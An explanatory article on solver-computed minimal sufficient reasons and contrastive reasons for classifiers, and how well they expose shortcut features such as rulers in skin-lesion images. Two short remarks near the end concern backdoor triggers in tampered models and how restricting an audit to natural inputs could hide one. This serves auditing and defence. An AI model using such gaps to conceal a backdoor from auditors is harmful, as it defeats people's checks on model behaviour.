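# Minimal Sufficient Reasons Computed by Solvers, and Whether They Can Detect Shortcut Features

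## What are a minimal sufficient reason and a shortcut feature?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it might classify a loan application as "grant" or "refuse", or a photograph of a skin lesion as "benign" or "malignant". Features are the parts of the input, such as the fields of the application, the pixels of the photograph, or properties of the photograph that someone has listed in advance. A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of features whose values in that input guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any one feature from the set breaks that guarantee.

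Researchers in automated reasoning began computing such sets for machine-learning models around 2018, because the sets come with a proof. A solver, a program that answers logical and arithmetical questions exactly, can check the guarantee for every input at once, whereas most other explanation methods sample a few. Researchers could use such a proof to find out whether a classifier decides on the right grounds, since trained models often do not.

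### Shortcut features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps a model on test data of the same kind as its training data but stops working on data that differ systematically. In their example, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original pictures, since a network could go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network has learned.

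Geirhos and colleagues describe a less artificial case from medical imaging, in which a classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well.

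*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct measurement of how surgical ink affects a neural network that detects skin cancer. The network was approved as a medical device for the European market and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet ink from a surgical marker. With the ink, specificity, the share of benign lesions that the network classed as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 moles to 58. Since the lesions were the same, the ink is the obvious cause, and the researchers suspect that ink had appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images. When they cropped out the ink, only 3 false alarms remained, fewer than the 17 in the unmarked pictures,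 so something else around the lesion, or the closer framing itself, probably affected the results too.

Rulers are a plausible shortcut of the same sort. Doctors lay them beside a lesion to record its size, so a ruler would predict melanoma in any collection where doctors had measured the worrying lesions more often. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) lists ruler bars, hair and ink among the defects of ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, and warns that models may associate them with particular types of lesion. Tests of trained models suggest that they do use shortcuts, but don't single out rulers. *CAMEO* (2026) cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the lesion was removed from the picture, so they were probably relying on rulers, ink, hair or the border of the frame. *More than skin deep* (2024), from the University of Washington's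 Allen School, describes an audit which found that hair or the pinkness of the surrounding skin influenced the output of at least one melanoma classifier.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what people wanted the model to do, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Nothing inside the model marks a feature as a shortcut, so an auditor has to name in advance the suspect features, meaning those on which the decision should not depend. A solver may be able to establish what part the ruler plays in a decision, but deciding that it should play none is a medical judgement.

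Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, care about shortcuts for a more general reason. A model that behaves well on every input its developers have tried may follow the rule they wanted, or another rule that happens to agree with it on those inputs. The difference appears only on inputs where the two rules give different outputs, and these may not come up until after release. More tests of the same kind do not help, but a guarantee that also covers untried inputs would be a different kind of evidence.

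### The definitions, on a small example

An invented classifier for photographs of skin lesions has four yes/no features: a ruler in the photo (R), an irregular texture (T), an irregular border (B) and hair (H). It outputs "malignant" if R or (T and B), and "benign" otherwise. In this example, texture and border are the medical signs, the ruler is a shortcut feature, and hair does not affect the output. An auditor of a real network would not know the rule, but stating it here lets readers check every claim below by hand. The four features allow sixteen different photos, of which the classifier labels ten malignant.

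The examples below refer to two photos. Photo 1 has all four features. Photo 2 has the ruler, the irregular texture and the hair, but its border is regular. The classifier outputs "malignant" for both.

The formulas below adapt those of Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field. Write κ for the classifier, v for the input whose classification is in question, vᵢ for the value of its feature i, and F for the set of all possible inputs. The symbols ∀ and ∃ stand for "for every" and "there is", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not". A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the decision κ(v) if every input that agrees with v on S receives the same class:

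Sufficient(S): ∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

For photo 1, {R} is sufficient because the model classifies all eight photos with a ruler as malignant. {T,B} is also sufficient, because the ruler and the hair can vary freely and the model still classifies all four possible photos as malignant. {T} is not sufficient, because the model classifies a photo with an irregular texture and no other features as benign. The set of all four features is trivially sufficient, since it leaves nothing free to vary. {R,H} is sufficient too, but the hair is unnecessary.

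Minimality gets rid of the passengers. A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient whenever one feature leaves it:

Minimal(S): Sufficient(S) ∧ ∀i ∈ S: ¬Sufficient(S − {i})

A sufficient set S is minimal if removing any single feature makes it insufficient. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. So if S without feature i is insufficient, every subset of S without i is too. Photo 1 has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, {R} and {T,B}. Photo 2 has only {R}, because any set without R allows a photo with no ruler and, like photo 2, no irregular border, which the classifier labels benign.

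A minimum sufficient reason is one with the fewest features of all:

Minimum(S): Sufficient(S) ∧ ∀S′: Sufficient(S′) → |S| ≤ |S′|

Here |S| is the number of features in S. Every minimum reason is minimal, but a minimal reason may not be minimum. For photo 1, {R} is the minimum reason, while {T,B} is minimal but not minimum. The difference matters because a program that stops at the first minimal reason it finds might return {T,B}, which does not include the ruler.

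Minimal sufficient reasons are useful even for a model simple enough to read. Marques-Silva gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions. For one input, the path from the root to the answer tests five features, and a person reading the tree would naturally give all five as the explanation. But two of them are enough to fix the output, and these two form the only minimal sufficient reason. In other trees, the share of superfluous tests on a path can be arbitrarily large.

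### Origin and names

The idea predates modern machine learning. In propositional logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true, and a prime implicant is one that would no longer do so if any condition were removed. The formula "R or (T and B)" has two prime implicants, "R" and "T and B". A minimal sufficient reason is a prime implicant that the input also satisfies. Photo 2 has a regular border, so it does not satisfy "T and B" and has one reason fewer than photo 1. For a benign photo, the reasons come from the prime implicants of the negated formula, so the absence of a feature can also be part of a reason. Artificial intelligence researchers had long used prime implicants for other purposes, such as diagnosing faulty devices.

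Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, brought them to classifiers. A Bayesian network classifier computes the probability of a class from the features and says yes if the probability passes a threshold. Shih and colleagues translated such classifiers into decision diagrams, which are flow charts of tests that yield the same decision on every input, and read the prime implicants off the diagram. In their example of university admissions, an applicant with work experience, a first application, a pass in the entrance exam and good grades gets in, and the decision has three minimal sufficient reasons:

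- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam
- a first application, the exam and good grades

Another applicant has the same experience and is also applying for the first time, but failed the exam and has poor grades. This applicant is rejected, and the failed exam and poor grades together are the only reason.

Shih and colleagues found a longer list with real data, using a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision on one Republican had 30 minimal sufficient reasons, and even the two shortest contained nine votes each. A single reason may therefore be one of many, and it need not be short. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) continues this work by addressing the translation for classifiers with more than two classes.

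The diagram produced by translation can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided the diagram. They wrote the model as a set of constraints and used a solver to check whether a given set of feature values entails the prediction, which let them handle neural networks as well. Marques-Silva traces the present field to these two teams, who worked independently.

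Each team chose its own name. Shih and colleagues used the term "PI-explanation", short for prime implicant explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues used "abductive explanation", after abduction, the search for hypotheses that would account for an observation. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason", which already implied minimality. The three names refer to the same sets for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. "Minimal sufficient reason" has the advantage of including both conditions in the name.

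### Contrastive reasons and relevant features

A sufficient reason answers the question why the classifier chose this class. One can also ask why it did not choose another, and what would have to differ for it to do so. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features which, if allowed to change while all the others stay as they are, can change the output. In two steps:

CanChange(Y): ∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

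Contrastive(Y): CanChange(Y) ∧ ∀i ∈ Y: ¬CanChange(Y − {i})

On photo 1, the verdict stays "malignant" if only the ruler is changed, because texture and border still support it. It also stays "malignant" if both texture and border are changed, because the ruler is still there. Changing the verdict to "benign" requires removing the ruler and one of the two medical signs, so the contrastive reasons are {R,T} and {R,B}. On photo 2, only the ruler supports the verdict, so {R} is the only contrastive reason.

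The two kinds of reason determine each other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, using Raymond Reiter's 1980s result on diagnosing faulty systems. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if no element is superfluous. A decision's minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive reasons, and vice versa. On photo 1, the contrastive reasons are {R,T} and {R,B}. A set that hits both must contain either R or both T and B, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {R} and {T,B}. Conversely, a set that hits both {R} and {T,B} must contain R and either T or B, which gives back {R,T} and {R,B}.

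If a sufficient reason S had no feature in common with a contrastive reason Y, one could change the output by altering only features in Y while every feature in S kept its value, which contradicts the sufficiency of S. So every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive reason. Conversely, suppose a set S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on S but receives a different class. The features on which that input differs from v include a contrastive reason, and S contains none of them, so S does not meet every contrastive reason. Hence the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

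A smallest hitting set of all the contrastive reasons is a minimum sufficient reason, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out. For photo 1, this is again {R}.

A feature is relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one of its minimal sufficient reasons:

Relevant(i): ∃S: Minimal(S) ∧ i ∈ S

The ruler, the texture and the border are relevant to the decision on photo 1, while the hair is visible but irrelevant. On photo 2, only the ruler is relevant. The texture is irregular there too, but it cannot contribute to a verdict of "malignant" without an irregular border. The same feature with the same value can therefore be relevant to the decision on one input and irrelevant to the decision on another.

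Marques-Silva infers from the duality that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive reason. We can therefore prove that the ruler is relevant to photo 1 in two ways. The first is to give the reason {R} and have a solver confirm that the classifier calls all eight photos with a ruler malignant. The second is to give the contrastive reason {R,T}, which three more photos are enough to verify: one without the ruler and the irregular texture, which the classifier calls benign, and two with only one of these features changed, which it still calls malignant.

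## What does a reason prove about reliance on a shortcut?

The ruler is relevant to the decision on photo 1, yet the classifier would still call photo 1 malignant without it. An auditor who suspects the ruler can therefore ask whether changing only the ruler would change a particular decision, and separately whether the classifier uses the ruler on any input. Darwiche and Hirth proved a theorem about each question. They were writing about fairness, so their suspect features are "protected" ones such as gender, and they call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it. The proofs work for any features that an auditor names in advance. Below, a decision "hinges on" the suspect features if changing only those features can change the output, and a classifier "uses" a feature if at least one of its decisions hinges on it.

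### When a decision hinges on a suspect feature

Write P for the set of suspect features and N for the set of all other features. The decision on an input v hinges on P if some input has the same values as v throughout N but receives a different class. This is the condition CanChange(P) from the definition of a contrastive reason, and it holds exactly when N is not sufficient. The first theorem links it to the minimal sufficient reasons:

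*A decision hinges on the suspect features exactly when every one of its minimal sufficient reasons contains a suspect feature.*

To prove it, suppose first that some minimal sufficient reason S contains no suspect feature. An input that differs from v only on suspect features agrees with v on all of S, so it receives the same class, and the decision does not hinge on P. Now suppose instead that the decision does not hinge on P. Then N is sufficient. We can go through the features in N one by one and drop each one whose removal leaves the set sufficient. The remaining features form a minimal sufficient reason, which contains no suspect feature because it is part of N.

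Photo 1 has the reasons {R} and {T,B}. The second does not contain the ruler, so removing the ruler would not change the decision. Photo 2 has only the reason {R}, and removing the ruler changes its decision to benign.

Different reasons for the same decision can contain different suspect features. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. One reason for admitting him consists of his grades and gender, the other of his grades and hometown. He is still admitted if only his gender or only his hometown changes, but he is rejected if both change. An auditor who suspects both rulers and ink must therefore let both vary at once.

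*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) states the same test in terms of contrastive reasons. A decision hinges on the suspect features exactly when some contrastive reason consists only of suspect features. In the paper's example, a bank lends to people who have a job and are either male or home owners. Alice has a job but is neither, so the bank refuses her. The only minimal sufficient reason is that she is not male and does not own a home. Her gender alone is a contrastive reason, so the refusal hinges on gender. Photo 1 has the contrastive reasons {R,T} and {R,B}, which both include a medical sign, while photo 2 has {R}.

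### When a classifier uses a suspect feature

The second theorem draws a conclusion about the whole classifier from a single reason:

*If a minimal sufficient reason for any decision contains a feature r, there is an input on which changing r alone changes the output.*

The proof constructs that input. Let S be a minimal sufficient reason for the decision on v, and let r be a feature in S.

1. Since S is minimal, S − {r} is not sufficient. So some input z agrees with v on S − {r} but receives a different class.
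2. This z must differ from v on r. Otherwise it would agree with v on all of S and receive the same class as v.
3. Let z′ be the same as z, except that r has the value it has in v. Then z′ agrees with v on all of S, so it receives the same class as v.
4. The inputs z and z′ differ only on r, and the classifier gives them different classes.

The converse also holds. If changing r alone changes the output on some input, then by the first theorem every minimal sufficient reason for the decision on that input contains r.

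Photo 1 has the reason {R}. Removing R from the reason leaves no features fixed, so z can be any photo the classifier labels benign, such as one with an irregular texture and no other feature. Adding a ruler to z gives z′, which the classifier labels malignant. This change shows that the classifier uses rulers, even though its decision on photo 1 does not depend on the ruler.

Not every decision reveals this. Photo 3 is like photo 1 but has no ruler, and its only minimal sufficient reason is {T,B}.

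| Photo | Minimal sufficient reasons | Does the decision hinge on the ruler? | Do the reasons prove that the classifier uses the ruler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ruler, texture, border, hair | {R}, {T,B} | No | Yes |
| 2: ruler, texture, hair | {R} | Yes | Yes |
| 3: texture, border, hair | {T,B} | No | No, although it does |

A second admissions classifier in Darwiche and Hirth's paper produces the same three cases, with a rich hometown as the suspect feature. Scott's admission has four reasons, all of which include his hometown, and he would be rejected without it. Robin's has five, three of which include her hometown. She would be admitted without it, but those three reasons prove that the classifier uses it. April is like Robin but does not come from a rich hometown, and neither of her two reasons includes her hometown. So even a complete list of the reasons for one decision may not reveal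 that the classifier uses a suspect feature.

An auditor who has only one reason knows even less. If the reason contains the ruler, the classifier uses rulers, but removing this one might not change the decision. If the reason omits the ruler, removing it would not change the decision, though the classifier may still use rulers elsewhere. For photo 1, a solver might return either {R} or {T,B}, so what the auditor learns depends on which reason the solver returns.

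The second theorem also does not establish how often the feature matters. For classifiers written as logical formulas, *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) shows how to derive a formula for all the inputs whose decisions would change if the suspect features changed. In the ruler example, the formula for malignant photos is "R and not (T and B)", which describes six of the ten malignant photos. The decisions on all six benign photos also depend on the ruler, since adding one would change the classification to malignant. An auditor can also add conditions to such a formula. For the second admissions classifier, Darwiche and Marquis ask whether anyone who failed the entrance exam could owe their admission to a rich hometown. Such applicants exist, and all have good grades and work experience.

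Frequency matters most for neural networks that take pixels as input. Almost every pixel has some effect on the network's internal scores, so almost every pixel can probably change the decision on some image close to the boundary between two classes. Proving that a network uses a certain pixel on some image is then no evidence of a shortcut. The first theorem is still informative here, because it applies to an image the auditor has chosen, and the auditor can treat all the ruler's pixels as a single suspected shortcut.

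### Testing a suspect named in advance

Applying the first theorem literally would mean listing every minimal sufficient reason, and Darwiche and Hirth note that a decision can have exponentially many. The theorem's proof contains a test that takes much less computation. A decision depends on the suspect features exactly when the other features are not sufficient for it, so an auditor can fix the other features, let the suspect ones vary, and check whether the output can change. For a neural network, this takes one query to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that the output is the same on every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample. Either result answers the question, so the auditor doesn't have to compute any minimal reasons.

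Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove the version for a single feature in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. A feature is in every minimal sufficient reason for a decision exactly when the other features together are not sufficient for that decision, and one check can test this. For most kinds of classifier, it is harder to find out whether the feature is in at least one minimal sufficient reason.

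If the only suspected shortcut is a yes/no feature, such as whether a ruler is present, the auditor does not need a verifier, because running the classifier with and without the ruler covers both possibilities. Researchers did something similar with real skin when they photographed the same 130 lesions with and without surgical ink. A verifier becomes useful when the suspected shortcut is something like a strip of several hundred pixels, which can take far more combinations of values than anyone could try.

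In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) developed a version for text, where the features are words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and they let these numbers vary only within a limited region, such as the smallest box that contains the k most similar words. A robust explanation is a set of words that fixes the output as long as all the other words stay within their regions. The suspect words might be the name of a film's director in a review, which should not affect whether the classifier rates the review as positive. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a decision depends on the suspect words exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one of them, and they used this test to find reviews whose classification depended on proper names.

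Their program searches for the robust explanation with the lowest total penalty, given a penalty for each word. To exclude suspect words, they give each one a larger penalty than all the non-suspect words combined. If the explanation the program finds still contains a suspect word, then every robust explanation does. This search can take many verifier queries, but their own proof shows that it is enough to check whether the set of all non-suspect words is robust. If any robust explanation avoids the suspect words, this set must be robust too, since fixing more words cannot break the guarantee. The answer holds only for the chosen regions, and a decision that does not depend on a name when k is small may depend on it when k is larger.

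Checking whether the classifier as a whole relies on a shortcut is also simpler when we already suspect a specific feature. A solver can search directly for two inputs that differ only in that feature but receive different classes. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, can solve this problem.

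Cooper and Bousdira also show where the two theorems stop working, since both assume that every combination of feature values is possible. Suppose that a company pays a bonus only to men, and that the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. For a woman who has taken this leave, no possible input differs only in gender, so the test finds no dependence on gender even though the rule considers nothing else. Her leave even counts as a sufficient reason for the refusal, because it implies that she is a woman. Cooper and Bousdira avoid this by discarding a reason if another one applies to all the same inputs and to further ones besides. Here, being a woman applies to everyone who has taken the leave and also to women who have not, so gender is the only reason left. They prove that the following three conditions on a classifier are equivalent if no constraint links the suspect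 features to the others:

- no reason for any decision contains a suspect feature
- every decision has at least one reason without a suspect feature
- changing only suspect features never changes the output

If the auditor ignores such constraints, the pair of inputs that proves reliance may also include an input that could never occur, such as a photograph no camera would produce.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has named

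Minimal sufficient reasons are worth computing when the auditor does not know which feature to suspect. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that methods for removing a shortcut usually assume someone has already identified it. The one-query test makes the same assumption.

Running that test on every feature in turn detects no dependence in photo 1, because the ruler alone or the two medical signs together are enough for the classifier's decision. Testing every group of features would find the dependence, but the number of groups doubles with each additional feature. Computing a minimal sufficient reason takes only about as many checks as there are features, and the result always consists of features that the classifier uses. For photo 1, the solver returns either {R}, which exposes the shortcut, or {T,B}, which does not.

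A reason for a real photograph may be a scattered set of pixels, so a person still has to recognise the shortcut, for example by noticing that many of the pixels lie on a ruler.

Since a single reason can miss the shortcut, an auditor might collect reasons for many inputs and count which features recur. In the ruler example, suppose a solver returns one reason for each of the ten malignant photos. Six of these photos have {R} as their only reason, two have both {R} and {T,B}, and two have only {T,B}. The ruler therefore appears in six to eight of the ten reasons, depending on which reason the solver finds for the two photos that have both. Hair never appears, although half of the photos show it. The absence of a ruler is part of every reason for all six benign photos. In principle, the absence of a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that forces a certain class, would similarly appear in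 the reasons for other classes.

Counting how often a feature appears in reasons can mislead when features depend on one another. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons, so a feature may recur only because it stands in for another. A high count also doesn't by itself suggest a shortcut, since medical signs should appear often in a good classifier's reasons.

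Researchers have tried similar searches with explanations that carry no guarantee. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the sound segments that explain a classifier's decisions and have several audio-language models describe them. A language model then lists the concepts that recur in these descriptions, and people check the list for possible shortcuts. Describing the segments in words addresses a problem that counting pixels would also have. A ruler can lie in a different place in every photo, so the pixels that recur may not be the ones that show it.

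Once a search has produced a candidate shortcut, the auditor can test it directly. *UNMASK* (2026) follows this order for text classifiers. It first screens a suspicious cue, such as a particular word, on training texts that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one associated with it. If the classifier predicts the associated label significantly more often on these texts than on a control group without the cue, the cue goes on to a second test, which uses altered versions of the texts. With minimal sufficient reasons, the second test could be the single verifier query, which would cover every permitted change to the candidate feature.

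## Over which inputs should the guarantee hold?

Someone has to decide which changes to permit before the solver starts. The set of alternative inputs that the guarantee must cover is the perturbation domain. In the ruler example, it consisted of all sixteen possible photos. For an arbitrary domain D, the definition of a sufficient reason becomes:

Sufficient(S, D): ∀x ∈ D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

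Enlarging the domain can only add counterexamples, so a set that is sufficient on one domain is also sufficient on any smaller domain inside it, but the reverse need not hold. If the solver tests a suspect feature such as the ruler and finds an input in D that differs from the original only in the ruler and receives another class, the decision also depends on the ruler in every domain that contains D. If it proves that D contains no such input, the ruler may still matter outside D.

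### Small changes to every feature

For neural networks, the usual domain is a small ball around the input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, define a distance-restricted reason as a minimal sufficient reason whose free features may move only by a bounded amount, epsilon (ε):

Sufficient(S, ε): ∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = κ(v)

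Here ‖x − v‖ is the distance between the two inputs. It can be the largest change in any one feature, which lets each feature change by up to ε, or the sum of the changes across all features.

Their example has three numerical features. The class is 1 if x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1, 1), and distance is the sum of the absolute changes. Without a limit on distance, the only reason contains all three features, because a large enough change in any one of them changes the class. With ε = 1, x₁ alone is the only reason. While x₁ stays at 1, the class changes only if x₂ + x₃ exceeds 4, and the sum can only reach 3. By the same arithmetic, the empty set is sufficient up to ε = 0.5, and all three features are needed once ε exceeds 2.

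Using small balls makes reasons easier to compute. An adversarial example is an input within distance ε of the original that receives a different class, and researchers have built many fast tools that search for one or prove that none exists. A distance-restricted reason is a minimal set of features that, when frozen, leaves no adversarial example, so the same tools can compute it. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as giving up global validity for a local definition that existing tools can handle.

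This exchange can be bad for detecting shortcuts. Suppose a classifier has two features between 0 and 1, the presence of a ruler (r) and the irregularity of the texture (t). It computes the score 2r + t − 1.5 and outputs "malignant" if the score is positive. Without a ruler the score is at most −0.5, so the classifier never labels such a photo malignant.

A photo with r = 1 and t = 0.5 has a score of 1. If each feature can move by up to 0.05, the score changes by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. The model therefore classifies every input in the ball as malignant, so the empty set is sufficient and is the only minimal reason. Yet setting r to 0 gives a score of −1, which means "benign".

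| ε | Minimal sufficient reasons | Lowest score if only the ruler changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | the empty set | 0.9 (malignant) |
| 0.4 | {r}, {t} | 0.2 (malignant) |
| 0.5 | {r} | 0 (benign) |
| 1 | {r} | −1 (benign) |

The row for 0.4 is the most misleading. At that distance, the score becomes negative only if both features fall, so fixing either one is enough to keep the decision unchanged. A solver might therefore return {t}, a medical sign, even though the classifier cannot output "malignant" without a ruler.

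A small-ball reason therefore measures local robustness, which depends on how close the input is to the boundary between classes. Whether a model relies on a ruler depends on what it predicts when the ruler is gone. Removing a ruler from a photograph means changing white plastic and black tick marks to the colour of skin, which changes many pixels by far more than 5% of their range, so every image in the small ball still shows the ruler.

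*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a system that computes distance-restricted reasons for image networks, and notes that an empty reason calls for a larger ε. It also describes a dermatology model whose explanation hides a bias, because it mentions only skin lesions although the diagnosis changes with skin tone. The paper uses this example to criticize methods without guarantees, but a proof over a small ball could hide the same bias if no image in the ball showed a different skin tone.

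If a feature appears in a small-ball reason, the classifier uses it. The proof in the previous section still applies, because both inputs it constructs lie within the ball. It restores one feature to its original value, and this never moves an input further from the original.

An auditor who already suspects the ruler can avoid the problem by giving each feature its own range. In the example, if r can take any value from 0 to 1 while t moves by at most 0.05, the only minimal sufficient reason is {r}. This doesn't help an auditor with no particular feature in mind, because every feature would need the wide range.

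### When the domain is too wide

Widening the range of every feature has the opposite effect, because more features then have to be fixed. La Malfa and colleagues observe that it is hard, and often impossible, to guarantee a text classifier's output over the whole space of word vectors. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at ε = 0.1 is already the full text. Across the texts they tested with ε-balls, explanations grew from 5 ± 5 words at ε = 0.01 to 7.5 ± 2.5 words at ε = 0.1.

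When the whole input is the only sufficient reason, changing any single feature, with all the others fixed, can change the output. Such a reason is useless for finding a shortcut, because it contains the suspect word along with every other word.

One problem is that most points in a ball around a word's vector are not the vector of any word. In most of their experiments, La Malfa and colleagues instead used the boxes around the k most similar words, because k was easier to interpret and tune than ε, and because verification took less time. A guarantee over these boxes covers every combination of those replacement words. But a box also contains points between the words' vectors, so a word may be included in the reason because of a counterexample that doesn't correspond to any actual text.

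The choice of neighbours matters too. La Malfa and colleagues trained their word vectors on the sentiment task itself, which draws words associated with the same class together. If a classifier has learned to treat a director's name as a sign of praise, the name's nearest neighbours are likely to be other signs of praise, and swapping them in would leave the output unchanged. A small k could then miss the shortcut, much as a small ε does. La Malfa and colleagues show that some decisions depend on proper names, and they found one of these with k = 27 and another with k = 375. Anyone replacing tokens in transformers, the networks behind current language models, faces the same choice.

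### Leaving out impossible inputs

A solver that is allowed to try every combination of values will often find a counterexample that could never occur, such as a pregnant man in a medical record or an image of random noise. The reason must then include an extra feature to rule it out. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) calls the assumption that all combinations are possible "usually unsupportable", and finds that background knowledge makes sufficient reasons substantially shorter. Contrastive reasons become longer because changing one feature may require changing another, as when changing a pregnant patient's sex in the record also requires changing the pregnancy.

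Gorji and Rubin (2022), in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. If C(x) means that x satisfies the constraints, the definition becomes:

Sufficient(S, C): ∀x ∈ F: C(x) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A". Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason computed without such constraints contains one computed with them. A reason can shrink from n features to one if the classifier outputs yes only when all n features are present and the first feature never occurs without the rest.

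Existing solvers can compute these reasons if they count every impossible input as a member of the class in question, so it can never be a counterexample. Counting them as members of the other class instead can make the reasons longer.

Gorji and Rubin assume that inputs violating a constraint never appear in any data. This assumption is dangerous when the aim is to find shortcuts. Take a classifier that outputs "malignant" exactly when there is a ruler (R), and a photo that shows both a ruler and an irregular border (B). What the auditor can discover depends on the constraint:

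| Constraint on the permitted photos | Minimal sufficient reasons | Does the test show that the decision hinges on the ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| None | {R} | Yes |
| Rulers appear only with irregular borders | {R} | Yes |
| Irregular borders appear only with rulers | {R}, {B} | No |
| Rulers and irregular borders always appear together | {R}, {B} | No |

In the last two rows, {B} is a valid reason even though the classifier's rule doesn't use the border. The test fails, as it did with gender and parental leave, because every permitted photo with an irregular border also has a ruler. In the third row, Cooper and Amgoud would discard {B} as superfluous because {R} covers more photos.

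This remedy does not work in the last row, where the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the real cue. The two reasons cover the same photos, so neither is more general. The most selective of Cooper and Amgoud's definitions keeps one of several equivalent reasons, and the one it keeps could be {B}. On the permitted photos, "malignant if there is a ruler" and "malignant if the border is irregular" are the same function. No method that uses only these photos can determine which rule the classifier follows, just as it was impossible to determine from pictures with the original layout whether a network had learned shape or location.

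An auditor should use only constraints that will hold wherever the model is used, such as that a date falls in exactly one month. A correlation in the training data is not enough, because it may be a shortcut, which is a correlation that fails elsewhere. Cooper and Amgoud suggest learning constraints from the dataset as future work. In an audit for shortcuts, this could make the shortcut itself a constraint, so that the solver would not consider inputs where it fails.

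Excluding unrealistic inputs can also hide a backdoor if somebody has tampered with the model. The backdoor's trigger may be a pattern that no natural photograph contains, and a domain of natural photographs would then leave out every input that could reveal it.

### Checking only a sample

The domain can also be a finite list of inputs, such as the training data. A set of features is then sufficient if every listed input that matches the explained input on those features receives the same class. Checking this requires no solver and no access to the model's internals. Cooper and Amgoud point out that this amounts to imposing an artificial constraint that only the listed inputs are possible.

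Reasons computed from a sample can be false outside it. For the first ruler classifier, "R or (T and B)", {T} is not sufficient for photo 1, but it looks sufficient if every sampled photo with an irregular texture also has a ruler or an irregular border. Reasons from a sample can also contradict one another. In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a mouse is a mammal because it gives milk and an eagle is not one because it lays eggs, but a platypus does both.

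In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) use a sample to identify reasons that must hold for every classifier that agrees with the sample. They merge two inputs of the same class that differ only in one yes/no feature, because that feature is unnecessary given the others. Repeating this step can remove more features. The method can establish a reason only if the sample contains every possible input that matches it. Establishing {R} for photo 1 requires all eight possible photos with a ruler, and each additional free yes/no feature doubles the number required.

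These reasons are therefore long unless the sample is nearly complete. On a dataset of 59 animals described by 16 features, the smallest reason for an animal had 14.98 features on average. On 3,196 chess positions with 36 features, the average was 33.68. The average was only 2.10 out of 6 features on a dataset of cars that contains all 1,728 possible combinations of feature values.

Samples are better at proving reliance. If two inputs differ only in the ruler and receive different classes, they prove that the classifier relies on the ruler, however small the sample. Mencía and colleagues note that the contrastive sets found in a sample are always genuine, in that changing those features can change the output, although a smaller set might also do so.

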